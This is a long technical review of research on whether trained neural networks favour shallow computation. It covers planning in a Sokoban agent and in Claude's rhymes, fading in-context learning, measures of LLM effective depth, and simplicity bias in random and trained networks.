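In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto marked targets on a grid. Boxes can't be pulled, so a careless push can make a level unsolvable. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that had learned the game by trial and error, with no built-in model of how the game works. The agent is a three-layer recurrent network that runs three times before every move, so each move involves nine layer updates in sequence. It carries its internal state over to the next move.

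Bush and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the agent's internal state at each square of the 8 × 8 grid to predict whether the agent would later step onto the square or push a box off it, and in which direction. Together, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets, and the routes changed as the agent kept computing. In some cases the agent first formed a direct route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one.

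To test whether the agent acts on these plans, the researchers built levels with a short and a long route. Without intervention, the agent takes the short one. They added the pattern for "never" to the agent's internal state at squares on the short route, and the pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. When the routes were for the agent itself, it solved the level by the long route in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on the layer they changed. With random patterns of similar size, it did so in about 30% of cases, with large variation. When the routes were for a box, the intervention worked in 56% to 81% of cases, compared with 4% to 32% for random patterns.

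The agent also used extra sequential computation when given it. Bush and colleagues made it stand still for the first five steps of a level, which gave it 15 extra runs through its layers, and its plans became more accurate over those runs. They repeated the test on versions of the agent saved during training. Only the versions that represented plans well were reliably able to solve more levels with the extra time.

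The agent seemed to build its plans from the boxes and the targets at once, and to extend them in several places in parallel. If so, it needs less depth, because a ten-square route takes about five rounds to build from both ends and ten from one end. This may be because the agent has only a few rounds before each move, which makes quicker plans more useful, rather than because of a preference for shallow computation. The evidence for this form of search comes from inspecting examples, whereas the interventions test only whether the plans affect what the agent does.

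### Choosing the rhyme first

Claude 3.5 Haiku writes a poem one token at a time, but Lindsey and colleagues found that it sometimes picks candidate rhyming words before a line begins, rather than when it reaches the end. When they gave it a first line about a carrot that ended in "grab it", it wrote a second line that ended in "rabbit".

Their trace showed that, at the line break, features for the sound of "it" activated features for rhyming words, including "rabbit" and "habit", which later promoted "rabbit" at the end of the line. When the researchers suppressed the features for those two words at the line break and added a feature for "green" from another poem, the probability of the final word changed accordingly. The same intervention at any other token had no effect.

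The model had therefore prepared the ending several tokens before writing it. Going from a sound to a rhyme to a candidate word takes several steps within the forward pass at the line break, although writing the whole line isn't a single deep computation. Training can produce such a plan even though the loss measures only next-token prediction, because the gradient from the error on the last word also reaches the earlier positions that attention reads from.

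Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in about half of the poems they examined, and their method gave them a satisfying account of only about a quarter of all the prompts they tried. They present the results as proof that the mechanism exists, not as an estimate of how common it is.

### When the extra steps pay

These circuits, like the two-hop lookup that gets from Dallas to Austin through Texas, show that training can find solutions that aren't shallow. But they are compatible with a preference for shallow solutions among those that do equally well, because in these cases the extra steps produced better answers. A one-layer model cannot copy new pairs of tokens. A weaker network got the chess puzzles wrong, and Leela learned from moves that an earlier version had chosen using search, so looking ahead brought it closer to its training targets. In Sokoban, an agent that doesn't plan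 pushes boxes into corners, where they get stuck. The pressure to lower the loss can explain why training built all of these circuits, and it would outweigh a mild bias against depth.

The input matters too. Leela receives the current board directly and can use its layers to compute future moves, while the Othello network that learned a collection of separate rules had to compute the board from the list of moves so far.

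Experiments on how in-context learning fades give a fairer comparison, because a shallow strategy and a deeper one both fit the training data.

### In-context learning that fades

Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained 12-layer transformers to label pictures of handwritten characters. Each example had eight labelled pictures followed by a ninth without a label. Three of the eight showed the same character as the ninth, so the network could find a match and copy its label. Each character kept the same label throughout training, so the network could instead store the labels in its weights. To see which it did, the researchers replaced the labels with 0 and 1 at random. Only a network that copies from the context still answers correctly after this change.

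The networks first learned to copy from the context, then gradually lost this ability while the training loss kept falling. Deeper networks lost it at roughly the same rate. An earlier study of the same task stopped training after 500,000 updates, before the ability reached its peak.

When Singh and colleagues added a moderate penalty on weight size, in-context learning no longer faded during the time they tested, and the stored labels faded instead. They infer that the in-context solution has a smaller weight norm than the stored labels that otherwise replace it, whereas in grokking the replacement has the smaller norm. Much stronger penalties made in-context learning fade again, but the network didn't store the labels either. The researchers suggest that stored labels replace in-context learning when there is no penalty because attention never matches perfectly. A head always copies a little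 from the wrong positions, so the in-context answer stays slightly less confident than it could be, and more confidence would still lower the cross-entropy loss.

### Is the replacement shallower?

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, looked inside a smaller network with two layers and no MLPs. Each example had two labelled pictures of characters and a third to label, from a set of 12,800 characters. The strategy that replaced in-context learning was a hybrid. The network's weights stored which label belonged to each character, but the network could only give that label if it appeared in the context. When the correct label was missing, accuracy was 0.08%, compared with about 0.008% for guessing.

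One layer is enough for this hybrid, and Singh and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer that learned it just as well. Their two-layer network still kept using both layers. When they removed the first layer's contribution to the second layer's keys, accuracy fell from 98.7% to 57.5%, where 50% is chance. Removing the first layer's contribution to the information that the second layer copies had a similar effect.

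The second layer hardly changed when the network switched strategies, and its induction heads kept copying labels from the context. The change was in the first layer, where heads that had marked each label with the picture before it began to attend to the label itself. Training had therefore adapted the two-layer circuit instead of replacing it with a one-layer circuit. Although the new strategy could run in fewer steps, the trained network still used two layers, and the 2023 experiments indicate that it doesn't have smaller weights.

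The shared second layer also helps to explain why in-context learning appeared at all. When trained on data that required in-context learning, the network made little progress for a long time. It learned quickly when the researchers gave it the second layer from the end of an ordinary training run and kept that layer fixed. So a strategy can be easier to learn because another strategy that needs some of the same parts is forming.

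Singh and colleagues summarise the competition in a small model. If $L_1$ is the error of the in-context mechanism and $L_2$ the error of its replacement, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = (L_1 + \mu)\,L_2 + \alpha\,\lVert a\otimes d\rVert^2,$$

where $a$ and $d$ are the parts that the two mechanisms don't share, and the last term raises the loss when both are present. If $\mu$ is above zero, a perfect in-context mechanism still leaves a loss of $\mu L_2$, so training goes on to build the replacement. If $\mu$ is zero, either mechanism can bring the loss to zero, and the one that forms first stays.

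To make the two strategies equally good in a real network, the researchers used the same drawing of the character in the context and as the picture to be labelled, instead of two different drawings. This makes matching easier but doesn't affect the other strategy. In-context learning then persisted in the two-layer network. It also showed no sign of declining in a 12-layer network, although it fades so slowly in networks of that size that even the one trained with different drawings hadn't lost it completely.

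Here training kept a strategy that needs two layers even though a one-layer strategy was available, which is some evidence against a strong preference for shallow solutions. But the two strategies differ in more than depth. In-context learning, the two-layer strategy, forms sooner and doesn't have to store labels for 12,800 characters. A preference for fewer steps could still exist if it was weaker than those two advantages combined.

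## Do trained networks use all their layers?

Singh and colleagues' two-layer network kept using both layers after it switched to a strategy that needs only one. For networks with dozens of layers, researchers have tried to count the layers that contribute substantially, a number they call effective depth. They measure it in several ways, some of which give low values for reasons that have little to do with how much the layers contribute.

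### Image classifiers that finish early

Galanti, Galanti and Ben-Shaul (2022), in *On the Implicit Bias Towards Depth Minimization in Deep Neural Networks*, asked after which layer a classifier has already separated its classes. At each layer, they averaged the network's internal representations of all the training images in a class, which gives one centre per class, and then assigned every image to the nearest centre. If $f_i(x)$ is the representation of image $x$ at layer $i$ and $\mu_i(c)$ is the centre of class $c$, the assigned class is

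$$\hat h_i(x) = \arg\min_c \lVert f_i(x) - \mu_i(c)\rVert.$$

The $\epsilon$-effective depth of a network with $L$ layers is the first layer at which this simple rule gets at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of the training images $S$ wrong:

$$\min\{\, i \le L : \text{err}_S(\hat h_i) \le \epsilon \,\},$$

or $L$ if no layer qualifies. Prediction depth describes how early a network settles one input, while this measure describes a whole training set.

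On CIFAR-10, networks with eight or more hidden layers separated the training classes almost perfectly from the eighth layer onward, which the researchers count as an effective depth of 7. Adding layers barely changed this number. They found the same on two sets of simpler images, averaging over five random starts, and proposed that every dataset has some depth by which all sufficiently deep networks separate the classes. The extra layers hardly changed test error either. In a narrower type of network, it was 26.6% with 16 layers and 26.5% with 20.

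The networks did use more layers when the data required it. Galanti and colleagues gave some training images random labels, which a network can only memorise. On CIFAR-10, with $\epsilon$ at 2%, the effective depth of a ten-layer network rose from 5 to 6 when 10% or 25% of the labels were random. On MNIST digits, with a much narrower network and $\epsilon$ at 1%, it rose from 5 to 10 when only 2% of the labels were random.

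They also used effective depth to estimate how well a network generalises. If a network's effective depth is below the minimum needed to fit the same data with a share $p$ of wrong labels, its error on new images should be at most about $p$, given some assumptions about how its mistakes are spread. For CIFAR-10 this gave a limit of 53% to 66%, compared with a true error of about 27%. The limit is loose, but the older theoretical limits they compared it with were all in the thousands or higher, which is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 1.

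Of all the experiments on effective depth, this one comes closest to showing a bias toward fewer layers. The networks fitted their training data and did most of the work in their early layers, although they had 16 or 20 layers available. But the tasks were simple, with ten classes of small images. The researchers always used weight decay, so the result may depend on it. They also caution that training may not find the lowest depth at which the classes could be separated, so it may reduce depth without minimising it.

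Another explanation involves no preference for depth. Any layer that pushes the classes further apart makes the task easier for the layers after it, so training does not stop early layers from separating the classes as far as they can. If seven such layers are enough, the network will finish separating the classes at the seventh. The remaining layers still contribute, since the classes became more tightly clustered as the researchers added layers.

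### What the second half of a language model adds

A language model has no small set of classes to separate, so researchers look at what each layer adds to the running total that passes through the network, called the residual stream. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, studied Llama 3.1 70B, mostly on ten problems from GSM8K, a collection of primary-school mathematics problems. If $h_l$ is the residual stream entering layer $l$, and $a_l$ and $m_l$ are the outputs of the layer's attention block and MLP, the layer's relative contribution is

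$$\frac{\lVert a_l + m_l\rVert}{\lVert h_l\rVert}.$$

This ratio stayed fairly steady through the first half of the network, fell sharply near the middle and rose again only in the last few layers. Over much of the first half, the layers' contributions partly opposed what was already in the stream, which suggests that the layers were erasing features. After the drop, the contributions mostly strengthened what was there.

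A smaller contribution could still matter, so Csordás and colleagues also skipped layers one at a time, passing the skipped layer's input on unchanged. They then measured how much each later layer's contribution changed. Skipping a layer in the first half changed many later contributions, whereas skipping one in the second half changed them little. Yet the model's output changed about as much in both cases. The late layers therefore matter to the output, but they work mostly independently of one another.

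They then skipped a layer only for the earlier part of the text and measured the effect on the tokens that followed. Skipping a layer in the second half of the network had almost no effect, except for a few layers at the very top. The results that later tokens can use seem to come from the first half of the network.

The logit lens gives a third view of the same change. A blogger writing as nostalgebraist introduced it in 2020. It treats the state after an earlier layer as if it were the last, and applies the model's final normalisation and output matrix $W$ to it:

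$$p_l = \text{softmax}\left(W\,\text{Norm}(h_l)\right).$$

The result is the prediction the model would make if the remaining layers added nothing. In Llama 3.1 70B, these early predictions began to approach the final one near the middle of the network, where the five most likely tokens also began to match the final five.

The lens only shows information in a form the output matrix can decode. A model may have computed an answer but stored it in another form, as GPT-J does when it stores a sum as positions on circles. If the lens doesn't show the answer at some layer, that is therefore only weak evidence that the model hasn't computed it yet.

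Together, these tests suggest that late layers each adjust the prediction a little. Layers that don't depend on one another could run side by side, so they add computation but little serial depth. The arithmetic rules of thumb in Llama3-8B fit this pattern.

A test on ten prompts could easily miss a layer that matters only for rare inputs. Csordás and colleagues tried to allow for this by recording the largest effect over all prompts and positions instead of the average. They also found an exception, Qwen 3 32B, which seems to use all its layers, with early layers mostly gathering information independently and later ones, from about layer 40, combining it across the text.

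### Harder questions and deeper layers

A model might use its depth adaptively, with little use of the second half of its layers on easy text but more on difficult questions. If it chained intermediate results, longer chains should involve later layers.

To test whether a model works through a problem's steps in successive layers, Csordás and colleagues erased one token at a time. At a chosen layer, they replaced the token's internal state with an average state, which carries no information about the particular problem, and checked whether the answer changed. If a model worked through a multi-step sum in order, it would need the later numbers until later layers. In Llama 3.1 8B, all the numbers mattered until about the middle of the network, and none mattered much after that.

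They also gave each question a depth score,

$$d = \frac{\sum_l l\, e_l}{\sum_l e_l},$$

where $e_l$ is the effect of skipping layer $l$ on later tokens. If layers 10, 20 and 30 have effects of 3, 1 and 0, the score is 12.5, and if the effects are 1, 1 and 2, it is 22.5. The score did not rise with the number of facts a question joined, nor with the difficulty of mathematics problems. The researchers used 20 examples at each level, which is enough to reveal a large shift toward later layers but not a small one. The result also has an innocent explanation for questions that join several facts. Models often fail to chain facts in a single pass, and a model that isn't chaining them has no reason to use more layers for a longer chain.

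Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, extended these tests to Qwen-2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and used three of the measurements to identify specific layers. The first is the layer where contributions change from erasing the residual stream to strengthening it. The other two come from using the logit lens to compare early predictions with the final one. They are the layer where the distance between the predictions falls below half its maximum, and the layer where the overlap between their top five tokens first exceeds 0.3. The table gives the results for base models on GSM8K, with percentages showing how far through the network each layer is.

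| Model | Layers | Contributions start to strengthen the stream | Distance to final prediction halves | Top five tokens start to overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28 | 61% | 82% | 86% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 28 | 43% | 86% | 89% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | 65% | 85% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 64 | 73% | 91% | 94% |

Hu and colleagues conclude that the share of effective layers is roughly constant across model sizes, and that models of every size leave depth unused. They found no greater effective depth in versions of the models that DeepSeek had trained to write long chains of reasoning. Those versions presumably reason better because they run more forward passes. Effective depth also changed little on harder tasks. For Qwen2.5-14B, the first measure gave layer 27 on everyday sentence completion and layer 30 on both GSM8K and problems from a 2024 competition for strong high-school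 students.

However, the three measures disagree too much to support one estimate of unused depth. In the 32B model, layers start to strengthen the stream about three quarters of the way through, but the top five tokens hardly resemble the final ones until the last few layers, so the model doesn't seem to finish early. The measures can also vary widely between datasets for no clear reason. On one logit-lens measure, a distilled 1.5B model had an effective depth of 20 on sentence completion, 24 on the competition problems, and 1 on GSM8K. The researchers call the measures somewhat unstable.

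### Family trees

Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?* that earlier tests defined difficulty too loosely and averaged over too many tokens to detect adaptive use. They used short stories about families, from which the model had to infer how two people were related. For example, if Michael has a son, John, and John has a sister, Elizabeth, then Elizabeth is Michael's daughter. Each story joined 2 to 10 such relations, with 100 stories of each length. The answer was always a single token, so the model had to work it out in one forward pass.

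The researchers applied the logit lens to the last token of each story. In every pretrained model they tried, words for family relations became readable about two thirds of the way through the network. In most small models, the probability of these words began to rise at the same layer whatever the story's length. In several larger models, including Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-7B and a 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 model trained for reasoning, it began to rise several layers earlier for short stories than for long ones. But accuracy on long stories was often poor, and in the Phi-4 model it was sometimes better partway through the network than at the end. On ten-relation stories, the lens gave the right answer up to half the time at middle layers and about 10% of the time at the last layer, where the most likely token was often a blank line to fill in.

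They also changed one relation in a story so that the answer changed, then copied the model's internal state at a single token and layer from the original story into the altered one. If copying the state of the altered word at layer 10 restores the original answer, later tokens have not yet received the relevant information from that word. In longer stories this transfer began at earlier layers, so the models spent more of their layers combining relations. These tests used about 30 stories per setting. One pattern, the earlier arrival of information at the last token, disappeared when the stories contained a wider mix of relations.

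The evidence became clearer when Curth and colleagues trained GPT-2 and Pythia models further on 1,000 such stories. They compared full fine-tuning, which adjusts every weight, with LoRA, which adjusts only a small addition to some of the weights, here those in the attention blocks.

| | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on new stories with up to 10 relations | high | high |
| Accuracy on stories with 11 to 15 relations | stays high | falls |
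| Longer stories become readable later in the network | no | yes, especially in larger models |
| Layers used to combine relations | more for longer stories | more for longer stories, and more overall |
| General language ability | kept | lost |

Full fine-tuning produced networks that used more layers for longer stories. The architecture hadn't changed, so a shortage of layers can't explain why pretrained models make limited use of depth on this task. The researchers suggest that having to keep predicting ordinary text limits which layers a model can use for extra reasoning. Early layers, for instance, assemble words from tokens and can't start combining relations without giving that up. A model that needs all its layers for a range of tasks can therefore appear not to use more layers when one of those tasks gets harder.

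The fully fine-tuned models fail on longer stories. The researchers suggest this may be because a network that has learned to use all its layers for ten relations has none left for an eleventh.

### Removing layers and rebuilding networks

Pruning removes layers permanently, usually to reduce the compute needed to run a model. If a model performs as well without a layer, the layer contributed little that the test could detect. Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, show that the result depends strongly on the test. They removed one layer at a time from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B and tested them on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions. When they scored the models by the probability assigned to each option, only the first few layers mattered. When the models had to write out an answer, removing middle or late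 layers also caused large losses.

Which layers mattered also depended on the task. On a test of looking up stored pairs, removing one of the first few layers of Llama 3.1 8B lowered accuracy by up to 80 percentage points, while removing later layers had almost no effect. On GSM8K, Qwen3-8B lost more than 50 points when Song and colleagues removed certain single layers, with layers 6, 23 and 35 among the most sensitive. They conclude that reasoning relies on middle and late layers.

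That conclusion holds less clearly for Llama. In one part of the study, Llama 3.1 8B loses accuracy on GSM8K when middle and deep layers are removed. In another, it depends mainly on shallow and middle layers, while the deep ones help stabilise the result. A large drop in accuracy after removing a late layer also doesn't show that the layer carries out a late step of reasoning. Removing layer 35, the last in Qwen3-8B, might do damage because the model can no longer turn a finished result into the right token. Small error rates also add up over a long written answer. If removing a layer spoiled one token in 200, a 200-token solution would contain at least one spoiled token about 63% of the time.

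Training networks with different numbers of layers avoids damaging a finished model. In *The Impact of Depth on Compositional Generalization in Transformer Language Models*, Petty, van Steenkiste and colleagues (2023) compared networks of different depths at each of three sizes: 41, 134 and 374 million parameters. They kept the parameter count equal within each size by making the MLPs narrower in deeper networks. After training the networks on ordinary text, they tested whether the networks could combine familiar parts in new ways. One task asked for the meaning of a sentence with "hedgehog" as its object, when the task's training sentences had used the word only as a subject.

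Deeper networks did better than shallower ones, even when both predicted ordinary text equally well. But on three of the four tasks, the gains levelled off after two to six layers, whatever the size of the network. Most of the gain came on sentences that put familiar words in new positions. Even the deepest networks failed when the sentence structure was new. Csordás and colleagues cite this study as finding that depth doesn't help with this kind of generalisation, which is too strong.

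For predicting ordinary text, adding layers kept helping up to greater depths. The best depth was 5 layers for networks with 41 million parameters, 12 for 134 million and 24 for 374 million. These networks are tiny by current standards, but they show that the number of useful layers depends on the task and the size of each layer.

### Numbers that are low by construction

Some measures of effective depth would be low even if every layer did something new. Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so the state after layer 64 still contains everything the first 63 layers added. Neighbouring states will therefore look alike whatever the layers do.

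Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, worked out how large this effect is. Their measure of effective depth amounts to

$$D_{\text{eff}} = \frac{L^2}{\sum_{i=1}^{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L} s_{ij}},$$

where $s_{ij}$ is the similarity, from 0 to 1, between the states after layers $i$ and $j$, and every state has a similarity of 1 with itself. If all the states are identical, the sum makes $D_{\text{eff}}$ equal 1. If they have nothing in common, it equals $L$. Now suppose that every layer writes an update of the same size, unrelated to all the others, so that no layer repeats another's work. The formula then gives

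$$D_{\text{eff}} = \frac{2L}{L+1},$$

which is below 2 for any number of layers. A 64-layer network of this kind would score 1.97. Someone who divided that by 64 would conclude that the network uses 3% of its depth.

Real models with at least 7 billion parameters scored between 1.15 and 2.30. Gahtan and colleagues measured sixteen language models, and fifteen scored below the value for unrelated updates, most by 20% to 44%. In further comparisons, they traced most of this gap to updates that resemble one another. The layers therefore repeat each other to some extent, but the researchers reject the conclusion that the models waste most of their depth.

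The relative contributions that Csordás and colleagues measured have a milder version of the same problem. If all updates had equal size and unrelated directions, the stream would grow with the square root of the number of layers. Ignoring the input's own representation, layer 5 would then add an update half as large as the stream it received, and layer 65 one an eighth as large. This effect would make relative contributions decline steadily, but it doesn't explain the sharp drop in the middle of Llama 3.1 70B or the results of skipping layers.

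A measure that isolates what layers compute together gives a different picture. Kim and Lim (2026), in *Functional Depth Is Learned*, start with two neighbouring layers. If $g_i(h)$ is what layer $i$ adds to a state $h$, the effect of layer $i$ on the next layer, $j$, is

$$U_{ij}(h) = g_j\left(h + g_i(h)\right) - g_j(h).$$

The measure is zero if layer $j$ would write the same thing without layer $i$. For three or more layers, it subtracts everything that any smaller group of the layers produces, leaving only what requires the whole group. It then divides the size of this remainder by the size of the last layer's actual contribution.

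The measure of joint computation rose during training in all seven models tested, which had up to 7 billion parameters, and for every group size from two to six layers. In Pythia-6.9B, it rose from 0.30 to 0.54 for pairs of neighbouring layers and from 0.02 to 1.40 for groups of six. (It can exceed 1 because it isn't a share of the last layer's contribution.) In a smaller Pythia model, the joint computation became concentrated in a band of layers fairly early in the network. This fits the finding that layers in the first half of a model build on each other's results, while those in the second half mostly don't.

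To check that the joint part matters, Kim and Lim removed it from the residual stream and compared the damage with that from removing a random direction of the same size. Removing the joint part did more harm in all 35 combinations of model and group size, and over a hundred times more in the largest models. This is an easy test to pass, because a model probably doesn't use most random directions. The method also leaves out neighbouring layers, so the remaining layers receive inputs that didn't occur in training, and part of what it measures may be the effect of those unfamiliar inputs rather than useful interaction between layers. Still, the layers came to depend on one another more during training, and a strong pressure toward independent, parallel work should have limited that growth.

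### Why late layers might do little

Late layers write into a residual stream that has already grown large. To change its direction as much as an early layer does, a late layer must produce a larger output, which needs larger weights, and weight decay penalises those. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) argues that the stream's growth causes the poor use of depth, which is therefore built into the architecture. Letting the late weights grow wouldn't help, according to the paper, because the stream would then grow even faster and the gradients that reach the layers would weaken. On this account, late layers would do little even if shallow solutions had no advantage.

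*DepthBench* (2026) provides evidence that architecture affects how fully networks use their layers. It compares transformers with different residual connections. In designs that carry several streams in parallel or mix the outputs of earlier layers at each step, deep layers kept doing distinct things, whereas in the others their representations became increasingly alike. However, the comparison used the same learning rate for all the designs, and the learning rate itself strongly affects the representations. Distinct layers also need not build on one another, so the result shows less repetition but not necessarily longer chains of computation.

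The training objective may also matter. A language model has to predict every token, including many that nobody could predict with certainty, so it gains from matching the exact probabilities of many possible words. Csordás and colleagues tested the effect of the objective by training networks with 244 million parameters from scratch on arithmetic problems. In some runs the loss included the question, whose numbers are random, and in others it covered only the answer. Networks used more of their layers when the loss covered only the answer. Networks that apply the same weights repeatedly also used more of their layers, even when the loss included the question. Sharing weights had also helped networks chain facts.

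On multiplication and division problems longer than those in training, training on answers alone rather than on questions and answers raised the weight-sharing network's accuracy from 36% to 63%, but the ordinary transformer's only from 41% to 48%. The evidence on layer use is thin because the researchers judged it by inspecting four examples. They also fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on arithmetic for 10,000 steps, and its use of depth hardly changed, even when only the answers counted toward the loss. The fully fine-tuned models in the family-tree study changed their use of depth more, but they were smaller and lost their general language ability during fine-tuning.

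In another experiment, Csordás and colleagues trained a linear map for every pair of layers to predict the internal states of Qwen 2.5 14B, which has 48 layers, from those of Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which has 28. The best matches were between layers at the same relative position, so layer 14 of the small model corresponded roughly to layer 24 of the large one. If training kept depth to a minimum, the large model should have reached the same point after about 14 layers and left more of its remaining layers idle. Galanti and colleagues saw something like that in deeper image classifiers, but the larger Qwen model spread the computation over the layers it had.

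The researchers tested only one pair of models, and the larger one also predicts text better, so it may have had more to compute. But Hu and colleagues also found that the number of effective layers, measured by contributions, grows with model size, from 16 in the smallest model in the table to 46 in the largest. Across 132 base models, Csordás and colleagues found that depth predicted benchmark scores even after accounting for width. Extra layers evidently help, though by a diminishing amount.

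The classifiers fitted their training images perfectly, so many solutions were equally good, and their low effective depth may reflect a bias in training toward shallow ones. A large language model never fits its training text perfectly. Using late layers to sharpen the probabilities lowers its loss, and using them for longer chains of reasoning instead might well raise it. Its low effective depth could therefore be the best that the architecture and objective allow, rather than a sign of bias toward shallow solutions.

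## Can speed, simplicity and small weights be told apart?

A solution that uses few layers often also has a short description and small weights, so a bias toward speed, simplicity or small weights could explain many of the findings on shortcuts, grokking and effective depth. The evidence is strongest for a bias toward simple functions, which researchers have found even in networks with random weights. Simple functions usually, but not always, take little computation, and a few theories and experiments help to separate simplicity from speed.

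### Random networks mostly compute simple functions

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, studied a small network with seven inputs, each 0 or 1, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU neurons, and a single output of 0 or 1. There are 128 possible inputs, so each function can be written as a list of 128 zeros and ones, and there are $2^{128}$, or about $3 \times 10^{38}$, such lists. The researchers set the weights at random up to ten billion times and counted how often each function appeared.

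A few functions appeared again and again, though almost certainly none would have appeared twice if all functions were equally likely. On the curve fitted to the counts, the most common function had a probability of about 1 in 89, the second most common had half that, and the 100th most common had 1% of the top probability. If the curve also holds for functions too rare to observe, the probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude.

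The common functions were simple. Valle Pérez and colleagues measured complexity with Lempel-Ziv compression, which reads a list from left to right and stores each pattern it has not yet met, so a repetitive list needs few stored patterns. If $\tilde K(f)$ is the complexity of function $f$, a result from information theory limits its probability to

$$P(f) \le 2^{-a\tilde K(f)+b},$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the network but not on the function. Each extra bit of complexity lowers the limit by the same factor.

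*From SLT to AIT*, a 2025 post by Lucius Bushnaq of the AI interpretability company Goodfire, shows why such a bias can arise without anyone building it in. If a 1,000-bit program does its whole job in the first 160 bits, the other 840 can be anything, so $2^{840}$ programs behave identically. A job that takes 300 bits leaves only 700 free, so it is $2^{140}$ times rarer among 1,000-bit programs. Similarly, a function that depends on few of a network's weights leaves the others free to vary, so random weights produce it more often.

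This evidence doesn't separate short descriptions from low compute. Valle Pérez and colleagues found that a function's probability also tracked the size of the smallest formula of ANDs, ORs and NOTs that computes it, which is roughly a count of operations. A network with seven binary inputs can't separate the two very far, because a table can compute any function of those inputs in seven rounds of two-way choices. No such function has a short description but requires a long computation.

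### Training mostly keeps this bias

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, tested whether training changes which functions are likely. They trained between 10,000 and a million networks on the same data, usually stopping as soon as a network got every training example right, and recorded how each network labelled a set of test examples. They estimated how often networks with random weights would give those same labels, counting only those that fit the training data. Almost no random network fits the training data, so they used an approximation that is exact for infinitely wide networks.

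The two probabilities agreed closely for several kinds of network, on images, film reviews and radar data. Gradient descent therefore seems to find roughly the functions that random sampling would, and the bias comes mainly from how weights map to functions. The optimiser and the batch size (the number of examples per update) had smaller effects.

However, Mingard and colleagues compared only outputs. Two networks that give the same labels count as the same function, even if one needs two layers and the other ten. The test therefore can't detect a preference for fewer steps among solutions that behave identically. Most of the experiments also stopped training too early to show a late switch between solutions, as in grokking.

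Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, point out that nobody had previously been able to change the simplicity bias much, so some other property could have explained why networks generalise. They varied the bias by replacing ReLU with tanh, a function that squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1, because larger random weights weaken the bias in tanh networks.

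They again used functions of seven binary inputs, training ten-layer networks on 64 of the 128 possible input combinations and testing them on the rest. About $2 \times 10^{19}$ functions fit such a training set. Networks that started with small weights learned simple targets much better than networks that started with weights eight times as large, and both did badly on very complex targets.

Even the networks with large weights had a strong bias towards simple functions, the simplest being about $10^{25}$ times as likely as the average function. But these networks still mostly produced complex functions, because the number of functions doubles with each extra bit of complexity. There are about a million times as many functions at 60 bits as at 40. In the networks with small weights, each 60-bit function was roughly a million times less likely than each 40-bit one, so the two effects cancelled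 and the network was about equally likely to produce a simple function or a complex one. With large weights, the probability fell too slowly to offset the growing number of functions.

The experiment changed simplicity by changing the size of the weights, so it can't separate simplicity from small weights in tanh networks. In ReLU networks, the size of the random weights hardly affects the bias towards simple functions, so small weights aren't always what makes a function simple.

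A simplicity bias also doesn't mean that a network always ends up with the simplest feature. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as compression, which minimises the total number of bits needed to describe a rule and correct the labels it gets wrong. Suppose a shortcut is right 90% of the time, and a better feature is always right but takes 1,000 more bits to describe. Correcting the shortcut takes about 0.47 bits per example, so the better feature gives a shorter total description after about 2,100 examples. Marty and colleagues found that as the training data grew, networks moved from simple to complex features in the order that the best possible compression predicts.

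### What the architecture contributes

Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, studied which parts of a network produce the simplicity bias. They gave networks random weights, recorded the output over a grid of inputs and measured the complexity of the result in three ways. One was Lempel-Ziv compression. Another splits the output into waves and takes their average frequency, weighted by strength:

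$$C(f) = \frac{\sum_k \tilde f(k)\,k}{\sum_k \tilde f(k)},$$

where $\tilde f(k)$ is the strength of the wave with frequency $k$. An output made of a wave of strength 3 at frequency 1 and another of strength 1 at frequency 5 has a complexity of 2. The third measure does the same with polynomials of increasing order. All three usually agreed.

Teney and colleagues found that nearly all random ReLU networks computed simple functions, regardless of depth or weight size. With activation functions such as tanh or sine, complexity rose sharply with depth and weight size. Layer normalisation and residual connections lowered complexity, while operations that multiply internal signals together, as attention does, raised it. The number of neurons per layer made no difference. They also built a network with no preference for any frequency. Gradient descent could train this network, but the network was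 practically useless, so gradient descent alone doesn't supply the bias towards simplicity.

These measures don't always match description length. Teney and colleagues count modular arithmetic as a complex function, which an architecture with a weaker simplicity bias can help a network learn. But the schoolbook algorithm for addition modulo 113 is short. A network biased toward low frequencies can have difficulty learning the function because its output drops suddenly from 112 to 0, and low-frequency waves don't easily reproduce that drop.

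Residual connections lowered complexity to almost its minimum at every depth, for every activation function tested. Teney and colleagues attribute this to the signal's ability to bypass layers. This links simplicity to shallowness in the architecture, before training begins.

### Deeper networks, simpler solutions

Adding layers can also make a network's solution simpler without making it shallower. Gissin, Shalev-Shwartz and Daniely (2019), in *The Implicit Bias of Depth*, analyse a model that multiplies each input by a strength $\sigma_i$ and adds up the results. The model stores each strength as a power of a weight, $\sigma_i = w_i^N$, where $N$ plays the role of depth. Whatever the depth, the model can represent the same functions, but training changes the strengths at a different rate:

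$$\dot\sigma_i = \sigma_i^{\,2-2/N}\,(\sigma_i^* - \sigma_i).$$

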